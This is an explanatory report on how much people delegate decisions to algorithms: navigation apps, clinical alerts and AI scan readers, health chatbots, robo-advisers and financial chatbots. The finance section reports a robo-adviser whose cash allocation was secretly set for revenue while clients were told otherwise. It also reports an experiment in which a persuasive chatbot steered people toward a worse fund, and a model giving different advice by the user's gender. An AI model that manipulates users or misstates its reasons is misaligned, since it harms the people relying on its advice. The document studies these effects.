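Trials of new systems produced lower figures. *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* (Djukic, Wilmink and colleagues, 2016) reports that around 50% of travellers in an Amsterdam app trial were willing to comply. *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice* reports that drivers' adherence in an earlier Berlin trial was "not high on regular journeys", and that they used the equipment less over time.

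### Why drivers leave the route

Habit is one reason people don't follow suggested routes. The Amsterdam travellers tended to stick to their preferred routes even though the advice was personalised. The Berlin drivers had a low opinion of the routes suggested for their regular journeys. A small time saving may also not be enough to persuade people, since Atlanta drivers wanted to save three to five minutes before they would switch routes.

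Local knowledge also affects whether drivers follow the route. On the weekday in Seoul, drivers often left the route near the start, typically to join a main road at a different point. In the RAC survey, 52% of users said their sat-nav didn't always identify traffic jams, and 44% complained about being sent down small or narrow roads. TaxiPoint's headline figure is that 84% of those who ignored the directions benefited from doing so. But a driver who takes a short cut never finds out how long the suggested route would have taken, so the 84% mostly measures satisfaction.

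Sometimes the route an app suggests doesn't match the driver's priorities. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow* (2019) cites a web survey in which drivers said they mainly considered which route was fastest. But when they had to choose a route home on a mock navigation screen, 49.1% picked the one that used the least fuel.

Some deviations are mistakes. On the Sunday in Seoul, drivers left the route more often near the end, where they missed motorway exits or went to the wrong place near a landmark. Logs record missed exits the same way as deliberate short cuts, so the share of trips off the route overstates how often drivers overrule the app. In a Bitkom survey, 18% of Germans said they would follow an app's instructions even if these seemed illogical.

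### Drivers who work for a platform

Professional drivers often depart from the computed route. Amazon ran a research contest to predict the order in which its van drivers made their stops. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) quotes the company's announcement that drivers "frequently deviate from those computed routes" because they know about parking, traffic and which stops go together. Amazon didn't release the computed routes, so outsiders can't calculate how often drivers deviate.

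Food couriers in China have a stronger reason to comply. They can choose the order of their deliveries, but *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) reports that some said they tend to follow the platform's plan to avoid missing deadlines. One courier complained that the software treated crossing a railway line as convenient when it required a long detour.

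Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied whether drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform followed its advice on where to find their next passenger. Drivers followed the advice less when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else. The algorithm was designed to improve the whole system, so a driver who ignored it may have been acting sensibly. Compliance at work also reflects deadlines and pay, so it is a poor guide to how often people follow an app's advice on their own trips.

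### When the app suggests the road you would have taken

Compliance overstates an app's influence because it counts trips on which the app suggested the driver's usual route. Amap designs its models to make such matches more likely. Guo and colleagues' model uses data on each user's familiar and habitual routes and is trained to pick the route closest to the one the user drove. Cheng and colleagues designed theirs to recommend the route the driver is least likely to leave. As these models improve, compliance will rise even if drivers keep taking the same routes.

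A better measure is the share of trips on which the app's route differs from the driver's habit and the driver takes the app's. It is the product of two rates:

share of trips changed = share on which the routes differ × share of those on which the driver takes the app's route

Clara, an invented driver, uses an app on 40 trips each year, 30 of them to familiar places. In the second year, the app has learned more about her usual roads.

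| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar trips on which Clara follows the app | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Familiar trips on which the app suggests her usual road, and she takes it | 22 | 27 |
| Familiar trips on which the app suggests another road | 8 | 3 |
| Of these, trips on which she takes the app's road | 3 | 1 |
| **Compliance, all trips with the app** | 34/40 = 85% | 37/40 = 92.5% |
| **Share of familiar trips changed** | 3/30 = 10% | 1/30 = 3% |

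Clara's compliance rises from 85% to 92.5%, while the number of familiar trips that the app changes falls from three to one. A company that published only the compliance rate would make it seem that she was handing more decisions to the app.

The unfamiliar trips need a separate count because Clara has no usual road there for the app to replace. She may have handed over the whole route on those nine trips. The product of the two rates in the formula measures how much the app changed. The second rate, 3 out of 8 in the first year, is a better indicator of delegation, because a driver who takes the app's road every time it differs from their own has probably also delegated the trips on which the two are the same.

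Amap already holds most of the data for this calculation, including habitual routes, suggestions and GPS traces. It is harder to find out what the driver would have done that day without the suggestion. Somebody who hears about a jam on the radio may leave their usual road without the app's help. A separate survey by Bitkom (2026) found that 92% of drivers and motorcyclists in Germany get traffic news from the radio, and 46% get it from navigation apps, up from 33% in 2022. Researchers could hide the suggestion on randomly chosen days and compare the routes. They would also have to define each driver's usual roads at the start of the study, since years of guidance can turn the app's choice into a habit.

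### When everyone follows the same advice

Route recommendations affect other people more than film recommendations do, because each one puts another car on a road that others are using. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of cars following a service from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with small random deviations to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge.

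When few cars followed a navigation app, traffic spread over slightly more roads than before. Once more than about 25–50% of cars followed one, depending on the city and app, traffic began to concentrate on fewer roads. When every car followed the app, the number of road segments in use was 12–14% lower in Florence, 4–7% lower in Milan and 10–14% lower in Rome. Main roads make up about 6% of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36%.

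Total emissions followed a less regular pattern. In heavy traffic, they fell at first in all three cities as more cars used the apps. In Milan, they kept falling with Google Maps and TomTom, and ended 19–22% lower. In Rome, the benefit disappeared as use increased, and with every car using Bing Maps, emissions were 9% higher than with none. In an earlier Google simulation of Salt Lake City, cited by Cornacchia and colleagues, Google's routing cut travel time by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%.

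Real traffic may be below the levels at which concentration begins. If drivers used an app on a quarter of their trips, as in the diary study, and kept to its route on two-thirds of those, about 17% of trips would follow an app. This is a rough guess that combines figures from different countries, and the share could be much higher on a congested commuter road. The simulated services also relied on typical traffic and couldn't react to jams as they formed, so live rerouting might spread cars out more. How far route diversity falls also depends partly on how much variety the researchers gave the unguided drivers.

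Competition between apps may not help much. The routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, and the results were similar when the simulated drivers used a mix of services.

Counting the individual choices people hand to an app doesn't measure the app's effect on traffic. If 1,000 drivers each let an app pick the road, the count is 1,000 whether the app spreads them over twenty streets or sends them all down one. A yearly measure of route choice would therefore also need to count the different roads that guided trips use. Counting individual choices also leaves out people who never open an app but sit in the traffic that guided drivers create, or change their own route to avoid it.

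## How far do doctors and patients follow algorithmic advice?

Doctors reject most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them, but in experiments many accept an AI's wrong reading of a scan. Many patients now ask chatbots about their health, but researchers know little about what they do with the answers. Evidence on doctors can't substitute for evidence on patients, because doctors can check advice against years of training, and a patient whose doctor follows an algorithm hasn't personally handed a decision to it.

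### Tools that advise, sort or decide

Most medical software gives advice rather than making decisions. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's system can check it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function, and show an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. AI image readers also advise, for example by marking a possible growth on the video during a colonoscopy.

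Other tools sort patients so that doctors see urgent cases sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial in four stroke centres. Software checked scans for blocked arteries and alerted the team by group message. Doctors still decided whom to treat, and among the 243 patients treated, they began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner.

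A few tools decide without a clinician. One checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can damage the sight of people with diabetes. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. Because no specialist looks at the images, a clinic that uses the tool has delegated this diagnosis completely, and there is no override rate to measure.

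*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three jobs that the same kind of software can do in breast screening: replacing one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram, sorting mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer, and assisting a radiologist during the reading. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, compared with standard reading by two radiologists. Much of what radiologists handed over was therefore reading they no longer did. A count of accepted and rejected suggestions would miss this.

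### Why doctors override most alerts

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined studies of alerts about drugs that may interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff at one site overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

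These override rates may reflect bad alerts rather than clinicians' independence from their software. Sánchez cites an independent test of a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 88% of its alerts were false alarms, so a doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden about 88 of every 100, only 12 fewer than a doctor who dismissed them all without reading them.

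Researchers therefore also ask experts whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The newer review by O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

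The override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians' overrides were appropriate. In one study in the older review, clinicians treating outpatients overrode 77% of alerts about allergies and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The experts approved of 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones.

Expert judgements also vary between studies. Two of the studies looked at overridden alerts about drug interactions in intensive care units, both starting in the summer of 2016. Experts judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. The alerts may have differed, but each research team also wrote its own criteria. According to Poly and colleagues, experts within a study usually agreed closely, but that doesn't make results comparable between studies that used different criteria.

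Overriding an alert can be a sign of careful checking. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed 1,243 alerts that recommended action on high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them. In 88% of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was to measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. But some doctors may have clicked the most convenient reason. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" reveal little about whether clinicians were tired of alerts.

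Doctors also seem to use information of their own. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these warnings. They overrode 60% when the patient had a record of using such painkillers, but only 4% otherwise. Many presumably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. The override rate also varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology.

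The design of the alert can matter more than the doctor's attitude. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. The hospital used the levels for different kinds of error, so the comparison isn't a clean test of alert design. Still, making more alerts mandatory would lower a hospital's override rate without showing that its doctors trusted the software more.

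Few researchers collect the data needed to tell these explanations apart. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They recommend measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts and looking for a sustained fall from an established baseline. The same records could reveal growing delegation if they showed clinicians accepting more of the alerts they should reject.

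### When the AI is wrong about a scan

In daily practice, it is often unclear whether the software or the doctor was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. This tests for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2023, and Sánchez describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists categorized correctly.

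| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read these mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The size of the effect in a clinic is unknown, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those from tools in clinical use and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

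In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the software missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The lack of a flag apparently made some readers less suspicious. An override rate doesn't measure this effect, because the software gave no advice for them to override.

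More recent studies also suggest that experience protects people, though not to the same degree. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study may have missed a small effect on the very experienced group.

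*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found smaller effects in radiography. Wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Overall, the feedback made both groups more accurate, even though the model performed poorly.

Some of this deference isn't specific to algorithms. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. If a hospital replaced a senior colleague's second opinion with software, its doctors might therefore defer no more than they did before.

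### Doctors who consult language models

Doctors have sometimes made too little use of advice from language models. In a trial of GPT-4, a 2023 model, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors who copied its answers would have done much better, at least on these cases. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions, or asked poor questions and never received them.

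This result is old for the field. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when doctors are trained in AI or follow a workflow designed for collaboration.

Doctors trained in using AI can still be misled by bad advice. Sánchez reports a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult a language model on six cases. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases for half the doctors, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

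Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Experienced primary care doctors stayed about as accurate when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. This is further evidence that two-answer experiments understate reliance, even among experts.

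Evidence from real consultations is rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a computer could distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who hadn't. The computer did little better than guessing, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. That seems fair for wholesale copying, but the notes wouldn't show that a doctor had stopped checking the chatbot's assessments if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion the doctor would have.

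### What patients ask chatbots

In June 2026, 28% of US adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 22% to learn about treatments, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Professionals remain the more common source. PBS reported a February poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, in which about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about three in ten from AI.

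*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026; later published in *Nature Health*) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot from January 2026. After identifying details were removed, a language model sorted the conversations into 12 purposes. Its classifications had been checked against those of human experts. Nearly one in five conversations were about personal symptoms or conditions. Personal questions were more common on phones, especially in the evening and at night, while paperwork and academic or professional research were more common on computers.

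Microsoft's own summary in *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that 10.9% of health questions asked what symptoms or test results meant and 9% sought lifestyle and fitness coaching. Someone who asks for a training plan may well follow it unchanged, while asking what a blood test measures is only a way to collect information.

The Copilot figures count conversations, so one person with a long illness might contribute dozens. They cover users worldwide, most of them outside the United States, so they aren't directly comparable with Pew's. They also don't show what people did afterwards.

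### What patients do with the answers

Pew asked about one actual decision, whether to see a doctor or other provider. Of those it questioned about health uses of chatbots, 29% had used one to help make that decision (Pew Research Center (2026) gives the question's wording). If, as the other figures suggest, these were the roughly half of adults who use chatbots, that is about 15% of all adults. This measures reliance at most, because the question doesn't ask what the chatbot advised or whether the person followed the advice.

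The figure also combines people who booked an appointment on a chatbot's advice with people who stayed home on its advice, and only the second group came close to delegating the decision.

In a poll commissioned by Ohio State University's medical centre, 51% of respondents had used AI to make a health decision without a doctor, and 62% had used it to look into symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). These figures are much higher than Pew's 25% for symptoms, probably because the two polls differed in their wording or in whom they asked. The share of people open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in the same poll, so people can apparently become warier of AI in medicine while relying on it themselves.

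The skin study is better evidence that ordinary people follow a medical AI's answer, though only in an experiment. With plain-language explanations from the AI, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the AI would improve their overall accuracy only if it was right more than about 62% of the time. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

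Following a chatbot's answer may also be reasonable for people with no better option. In Pew's survey, 43% of the same respondents used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, and 35% to ask about things they were uncomfortable discussing. PBS reported signs that some people turn to AI because they struggle to get professional care. Without a chatbot, these people may have guessed or searched the web rather than seen a doctor.

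Researchers could measure how much patients hand over to chatbots by asking people what they plan to do about a symptom, before they consult a chatbot, and asking them a few weeks later what they did. This would be a version of the two-answer experiment with real decisions. It would still need a comparison group without the chatbot, because people may also change their plans when their symptoms change or after they talk to their families.

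### Why patients are uneasy about their doctors' AI

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% said they would be comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that another 10% were unsure, and that 43% of people with higher incomes were comfortable, compared with 22% of those with lower incomes.

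The 60% matches the figure in Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), from before most people had used a chatbot. The share who were comfortable was 39% then, so it seems to have fallen by nine points. But the two 2023 figures add up to 99%, leaving almost no one unsure, so much of the fall could come from a new answer option rather than from people changing their minds.

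People can be uneasy about a doctor's AI and still use chatbots heavily, because they choose when to ask a chatbot and can ignore its answer, but have little control over what their doctor consults. Patients often don't know whether their doctor uses AI, so surveying them can't measure how much doctors use it. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, cites another Pew report in which 16% of adults said a clinician had used AI in their care, 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure.

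Patients also distinguish between AI that helps and AI that makes the final decision. Yam and colleagues found that 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, but only 26% would accept it without a human's final review. Just 5% would let AI decide insurance claims on its own, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. But human review may protect patients less than they expect. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions less than half the time.

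## How many financial choices do people leave to algorithms?

People let software pay their bills and invest their pensions every month, but they rarely ask a chatbot to do either. In a three-month sample of Americans' chats about financial services, users asked the AI to carry out an action in 0.3% of chats. Chat records don't cover standing orders, pension funds or robo-advisers, so a count of financial choices left to algorithms depends heavily on which systems it includes.

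### From default pensions to chatbots

The table lists four common arrangements, starting with the one in which people usually hand over the most.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Default pension fund | Invests every contribution | Whether to stay in the fund |
| Robo-adviser | Chooses investments and trades | Goals, and how much to invest |
| Automatic payment | Pays on the due date | Whom to pay, and often how much |
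| Chatbot | Informs or advises | Whether to follow the advice, and how |

Many employers enrol workers in a pension automatically, and the contributions go into a fund that the employer or provider chose unless the worker picks another. Some of these default funds are target-date funds, which move savings from shares into bonds as retirement approaches. A worker can hold one for decades without comparing or checking anything. With a standing order, the customer chooses both the payee and the sum, and the software only makes the payment.

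Standing orders and target-date funds follow fixed rules that people wrote. A chatbot is a learned system, so its answers come from patterns in its training data. Robo-advisers can be either type, but many apply standard portfolio formulas that the company's staff chose.

A count of the financial choices people leave to algorithms is high if it includes fixed rules and much lower if it includes only learned systems. Either count can jump without anyone becoming more willing to trust software. The first jumps if a government makes pension enrolment automatic, and the second could jump if a robo-adviser replaced its formula with a learned model without its clients noticing. Separate counts for fixed rules and learned systems would be easier to interpret.

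When a company builds its own decision into an algorithm as a fixed rule, clients are leaving that decision to the company, though they may think it was calculated. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Schwab had pre-set the cash share in its robo-adviser's portfolios to reach minimum revenue targets, according to Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*. Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the cash share.

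### How many people use a robo-adviser

US filings don't provide a usable total of the financial choices people leave to algorithms. Advisers registered with the SEC had 73.7 million clients and managed $176.8 trillion in 2025, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand* (2026). These totals combine human and automated advisers. The dollar figure also includes the assets of large investment funds, and it can count the same assets twice when two advisers both report them.

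The closest category in the filings is "internet advisers", firms that advise clients only through digital platforms. The Investment Adviser Association's *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (2025) counts 17 in 2017, 263 in 2022 and 211 in 2024. The fall after 2022 is poor evidence of declining interest, because the SEC tightened the rules after becoming concerned that some firms were misusing the category. Only 119 of the 211 confirmed that they met the new conditions. The category exists to let small platforms register with the SEC, so robo-advisers with enough assets to register in the ordinary way don't need it.

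YouGov's *DIY investors* reports that about one in ten Americans who manage their own investments have some of them with a robo-adviser. The survey counts someone who tried a robo-adviser with $500 the same as someone who invested their life savings. It may also miss the heaviest users, because people who have handed everything to a robo-adviser may not consider themselves do-it-yourself investors.

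The services also differ in how much of the decision they take over. *Robo-Advising for Small Investors* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021) studies a service for French employee savings plans that proposes a portfolio and alerts savers when their holdings drift too far from it. A saver who ignores the alerts has delegated much less than a client whose program trades automatically.

Handing a portfolio over to software can change it a lot. In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) followed US investors who had managed their own money before joining a large service that combines software with human advisers. After joining, they held fewer individual stocks and actively managed funds, held more low-cost index funds, and no longer favored domestic investments. Comparing portfolios before and after the handover comes closer to measuring how much the software affects decisions than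 counting accounts does, although some of these investors may have joined because they already wanted to change their portfolios.

### Do clients overrule the software?

Losses are a good test of delegation because they give clients an obvious reason to take back control. On 24 August 2015, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1,100 points in five minutes. InvestmentNews' *For robo-advisers, the next bear market will be a big test* (2016) reports that logins jumped at Betterment and Wealthfront, two of the largest independent robo-advisers, but Wealthfront's chief executive said that fewer than 1% of clients acted.

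This suggests that many clients checked their accounts and then left the software in charge. But the figure comes from a company with a reason to make its clients look calm, and a sudden fall tests people less than a year of losses would. In peer-to-peer lending, where people lend money to strangers through a website, investors who used a robo-adviser were less patient. They adjusted their use of it in response to its recent results, which often reduced their earnings.

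Clients can also overrule a robo-adviser at the start, by choosing a different level of risk from the one it recommends. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) tested whether explanations make people more likely to accept the recommendation. They showed randomly chosen real clients of a leading French robo-adviser a graphical explanation of what had produced their risk score, while others saw the usual screens. The explanations didn't increase acceptance, although earlier research had led many to expect they would.

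People seem to follow investment advice more closely when a human adviser works with the AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where some customers received investment advice from an AI alone and others from a banker who worked with the AI and had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse, and customers who received the joint advice followed it more closely in their final investments. These customers are hard to classify in a measure of delegation to algorithms, because they may have been trusting the banker.

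### What 1.5 million prompts show

The most detailed evidence on chatbots and money comes from the August 2026 study that introduced the inform, shape and act scale. Bilal and colleagues at the consultancy Stripe Partners analysed 1.53 million prompts that 2,499 people in the US and 3,805 in India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025.

The researchers split long sessions into conversations on a single topic. In the US, 5.1% of these conversations were about financial services, and 50.0% of users had at least one such conversation. In India, the figures were 6.3% and 44.3%. A trained classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then labelled each conversation by what the user wanted.

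| Level | US chats | Indian chats | US users | Indian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% | 39.5% | 32.9% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The shares of chats add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several labels. For example, someone who asks for the interest rate on a savings account and then asks how it compares with other banks' rates is seeking information and asking for analysis. In the US, at least 22% of the chats had both labels, since 63.5% and 58.6% add up to 122.1%.

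The 58.6% figure overstates how often people sought advice on a choice. The largest group at the "shape" level, with 27.8% of US chats, was solving problems such as a double charge or possible fraud. Requests to find the best product or strategy, which are closer to handing over a choice, appeared in 14.4% of US chats, and 22.6% of US users made at least one.

Almost every request at the "act" level gave the AI exact instructions. "Act" requests that left it some freedom to decide rounded to 0.0% in both countries. In Bilal and colleagues' breakdown, 62% of the US chats with exact instructions mentioned payments or transfers and 31% mentioned budgeting. This suggests a broader range of uses than their description of "act" requests as almost all budgeting and tracking.

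### How reliable is the 0.3%?

The percentage represents very few conversations. Of the 291,900 conversations in the US data, about 14,900 concerned financial services, and in about 45 of those the user asked the AI to act. About 20 people, or 0.8% of US users, made such a request.

With so few cases, small classification errors matter. Researchers often summarise a classifier's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of its labels that are right, and recall (R), the share of the right labels that it finds:

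F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier scored 0.706. If precision and recall were equal, about 29% of its labels would be wrong and it would miss about 29% of the correct labels. The totals for "inform" and "shape" are probably more accurate than that, because confusing two purposes at the same level doesn't change the level's total. This doesn't apply to the "act" figure. If the classifier wrongly applied that label to one ordinary chat in 500, those errors would account for about 30 of the 45 cases.

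The classifier may also have missed real requests. The researchers found so few examples of the three kinds of "act" request that they had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write more for training, and these made up between 82% and 96% of the training examples for those kinds. People may phrase such requests differently from a model. If the test examples came from the same mixture, the classifier's score is weak evidence of how well it recognises real requests.

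The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to share their chat histories, and people with sensitive finances may have declined. They were also younger than the general population. In the US, 58.2% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29.0% of the population, and in India the figures were 89.4% and 41.2%. Younger adults are more willing to give AI control, so the full population might delegate even less.

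The age of the data probably matters more. In late 2025 most people had no chatbot that could move their money, so they had little reason to ask one to do so. The 0.3% is a useful baseline for later years, but it doesn't show how many people would delegate to today's agents. It also excludes everything people automate outside chatbots. A standing order at a bank would not appear, even if it did the same thing as "Auto-invest monthly", which would count as an "act" request in a chat.

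As with the health chats, the researchers had no record of what users did afterwards.

### Does the advice change what people do?

Survey estimates of how many people ask AI about money vary. In November 2025, *Over half of UK adults turn to AI platforms for financial advice* (Gerace, 2025) reported a study for Lloyds Banking Group estimating that 28.8 million UK adults had done so in the past year. Five months later, a survey company questioned 5,026 adults with a bank account for Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* found that 16% of those who managed any personal finances currently used AI to help. The Lloyds study covered any use over a year, while the FCA survey covered current use for specific tasks such as budgeting or tax, so the lower figure doesn't show that use fell.

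Among the 630 people in the FCA survey who had used AI when choosing a financial product, 14–25% said they followed its suggestion, depending on the product. Another 62–80% compared it with other information, and 2–6% ignored it. People could give several answers, so some who followed the AI's suggestion had checked it first. If a similar share of all 630 followed the AI's suggestion, that would be roughly 2–3% of everyone surveyed, and fewer did so without checking it.

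Younger investors seem more relaxed about checking, at least in principle. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI, but 86% understood the need to check its sources, so at least 24% must have agreed with both.

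In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen if people followed AI's financial advice. They recruited US adults online, asked them to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 people's answers. Of these adults, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of a life, they took a request written by someone in similar circumstances, changed the figures to match the simulated person's, and gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random changes in pay, employment and investment returns then determined the person's finances at the start of the next year.

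More than 99% of the simulated people owned shares, and nearly everyone over 30 had substantial savings, unlike many of the real respondents. The advice was weaker after a shock. People who followed it cut spending too sharply when they lost a job, even if they had savings, and let their portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them.

The chatbot also introduced options that people hadn't considered. Only 3.6% of respondents mentioned high-yield savings accounts, but 59% of the chatbot's answers did. Requests written by men led to about 5% more wealth at retirement than requests written by women. Two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from what men and women wrote. The rest came from the model treating the same request differently when the researchers labelled the writer as a man or a woman.

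These results show how much could change if everyone followed the chatbot's advice, which nobody expects. Choukhmane said in Vereckey's article for MIT's business school that "we know very little" about whether people act on it.

A chatbot designed to persuade can change which fund people choose. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund had less influence than the chatbot.

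At least a fifth of participants therefore chose differently because of the chatbot. This is one of the few estimates of a causal share for financial advice. The funds were imaginary, however, and a chatbot with no instructions to sell may sway people less. The chatbot changed these choices without handling anyone's money, so a measure that counted only "act" requests would miss all of its influence.

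### Agents with access to accounts

In the FCA survey, 14% of those who used AI for personal finance tasks gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software, which is about 2% of everyone surveyed. The share who let AI move money is probably smaller, because these figures would also include people whose AI only reads their bank statements.

The survey also described hypothetical services and asked people whether they would use them. Some 36% said they definitely or probably would use AI that only makes recommendations. The share fell to 30% for AI that asks permission before each action, and to 20% for AI that acts alone within goals or instructions the customer has set. For AI acting alone, people were most open to letting it manage their insurance (24%) and least open to letting it move money between their accounts (16%).

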